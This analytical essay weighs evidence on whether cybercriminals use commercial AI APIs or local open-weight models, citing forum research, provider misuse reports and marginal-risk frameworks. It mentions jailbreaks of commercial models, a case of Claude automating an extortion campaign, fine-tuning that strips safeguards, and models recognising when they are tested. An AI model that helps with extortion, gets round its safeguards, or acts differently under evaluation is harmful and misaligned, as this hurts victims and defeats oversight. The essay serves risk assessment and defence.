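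Most AI tools that forum members adopted were mainstream, legitimate products. Members were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone used them successfully. People who said they had built one of these products admitted it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT.

From late 2024, members complained that ways around the safeguards of commercial models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to offline open-weight models, which don't change after the user downloads them. But members generally found that these models were slower, much less useful and needed a lot of computing power. From January 2026, they began adopting Claude in large numbers for programming, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did.

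Forum members mostly wanted the models to do ordinary programming, such as building a website or fixing an error, which a provider has no obvious reason to refuse. For the specifically criminal parts, they mostly relied on scripts that other people had already written. If the provider is unlikely to cut them off, they gain little by switching to a weaker model.

The researchers had a similar experience when they used a small open-weight model from OpenAI to sort the threads. They ran it locally to keep the sensitive data under their control. About 80% of the threads it selected were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong category, so the researchers had to do much of the work themselves.

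Providers have also reported criminals using commercial models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to automate much of an extortion campaign, including deciding how much money to demand. The instructions passed through Anthropic's systems, so the company could see that the attacker had told Claude to communicate in Russian. The attacker evidently either accepted the risk of leaving such evidence with a provider or didn't consider it.

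Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and weapons development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos families. Stricter safeguards may have kept criminals away from Fable, but Fable was also on sale for only about two months of the period covered.

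### What resold access protects

Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold accounts for the main chatbots, which fits the NCSC's warning about illegal resellers. A resold account can hide the buyer's name and payment details from the provider, but the provider can still log the requests, refuse them and close the account.

Buyers may mainly want a discount, since many forum members reached their usage limits quickly and were looking for cheap premium accounts. They risk paying for nothing, because since January 2026 more sellers have taken money for access to Claude that they couldn't provide.

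The popularity of resold accounts suggests that many criminals want a leading commercial model enough to accept its safeguards. Those who mainly want to hide their identity may see a resold account as a compromise that gives them some privacy without the lower quality of a local model.

### Why the known cases are misleading

Anthropic can detect misuse of Claude but not misuse of a model on someone's home computer. Its reports therefore describe criminals caught using Claude, no matter how many others use it undetected or run their own models.

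Known cases can greatly overstate the share of criminals who use APIs. Suppose there are 1,000 criminals, half using APIs and half running models locally. If providers detect 20% of the first group and investigators find 1% of the second, the public will hear about 100 API users and five local users. About 95% of the known cases will involve APIs, though only half of the criminals use them.

SentinelOne acknowledges this problem and calls security researchers' knowledge of how attackers use AI "severely limited". Most of the information comes from providers, and some from victims who find traces of a model after a break-in. SentinelOne still predicts that the most capable criminal groups will move to models they host themselves. This is plausible, but its main evidence is growing interest in open models and some early, clumsy prototypes.

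The evidence for local use has the opposite bias. SentinelOne scanned only for servers running downloaded models, so it could not have found criminals who use Claude. Hughes and colleagues also point out that security companies have a commercial reason to present a few experiments as a major threat.

Their forum study avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what providers detect, but it covers only forums that anyone can join. Professional gangs and government hackers may talk elsewhere, and people who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues think a widespread change would still have shown up on the forums, because members would have started selling tools and guides.

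The forum data also end in July 2026, before the increase in attacks that the NCSC described. Criminals' preferences could change quickly as open-weight models such as Zhipu's get better at hacking. In the earlier example, if the local model's success rate rose from 40% to 55%, it would be the better choice whenever the chance of being cut off exceeded about 8%.

The evidence supports the claim for people who make abuse imagery, but not for ordinary cybercriminals, at least until mid-2026. There is too little evidence to say whether it holds for the most capable groups. Investigators could learn more by checking seized computers for downloaded models, but this would show only what the criminals who got caught were using.

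### How much do open weights add?

If criminals can already misuse Claude, publishing another model might not make much difference. The usual measure of that difference is marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), commissioned by the British government, defines this as how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. It reports broad agreement that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

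OpenAI used a similar test in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company put more emphasis than usual on how much a model added to existing technology, because it could do little to intervene after the release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models and with open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2.

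By this standard, a new open-weight model probably adds little for a criminal who needs help with a website. The NCSC's warning partly supports this, since it said the tools that attackers' AI agents use gave typical attackers no new capability. But it also said AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A model can therefore add to the risk without giving attackers new capabilities, and a test of capabilities alone would not detect this.

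Better API safeguards also increase the marginal risk from open-weight models, because criminals then gain more by running a model locally. In the example with one account, a provider that cuts off 40% of criminals reduces their success rate to 36%, so a local model with a 40% success rate adds only four percentage points. If the provider cuts off 90%, the success rate through the API falls to 6% and the local model adds 34 points.

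Comparing an open-weight model with the best closed one can be misleading, because most criminals can't get Claude Mythos 5.2, only Fable 5.2 with its filters. An open-weight model weaker than both could still give them abilities that Fable's filters block. This also limits how much time defenders gain when a developer withholds a model.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the idea of marginal risk but criticises how developers use it. Most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives, so claims that a release adds little risk may not be based on measurements. A comparison at release also can't show how much harm the model will do later, because users can fine-tune it in ways that weaken its safeguards. Safety tests are also becoming less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

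Small increases can also add up. If ten successive releases each raise criminals' success rate by three percentage points, every developer can say that its own model made little difference, but together the ten models have raised the rate by 30 points. Comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as what criminals could do in 2024, would show the total increase.

Published weights also let researchers find flaws and let companies keep their data private, so criminal use alone does not show that developers should never publish them.
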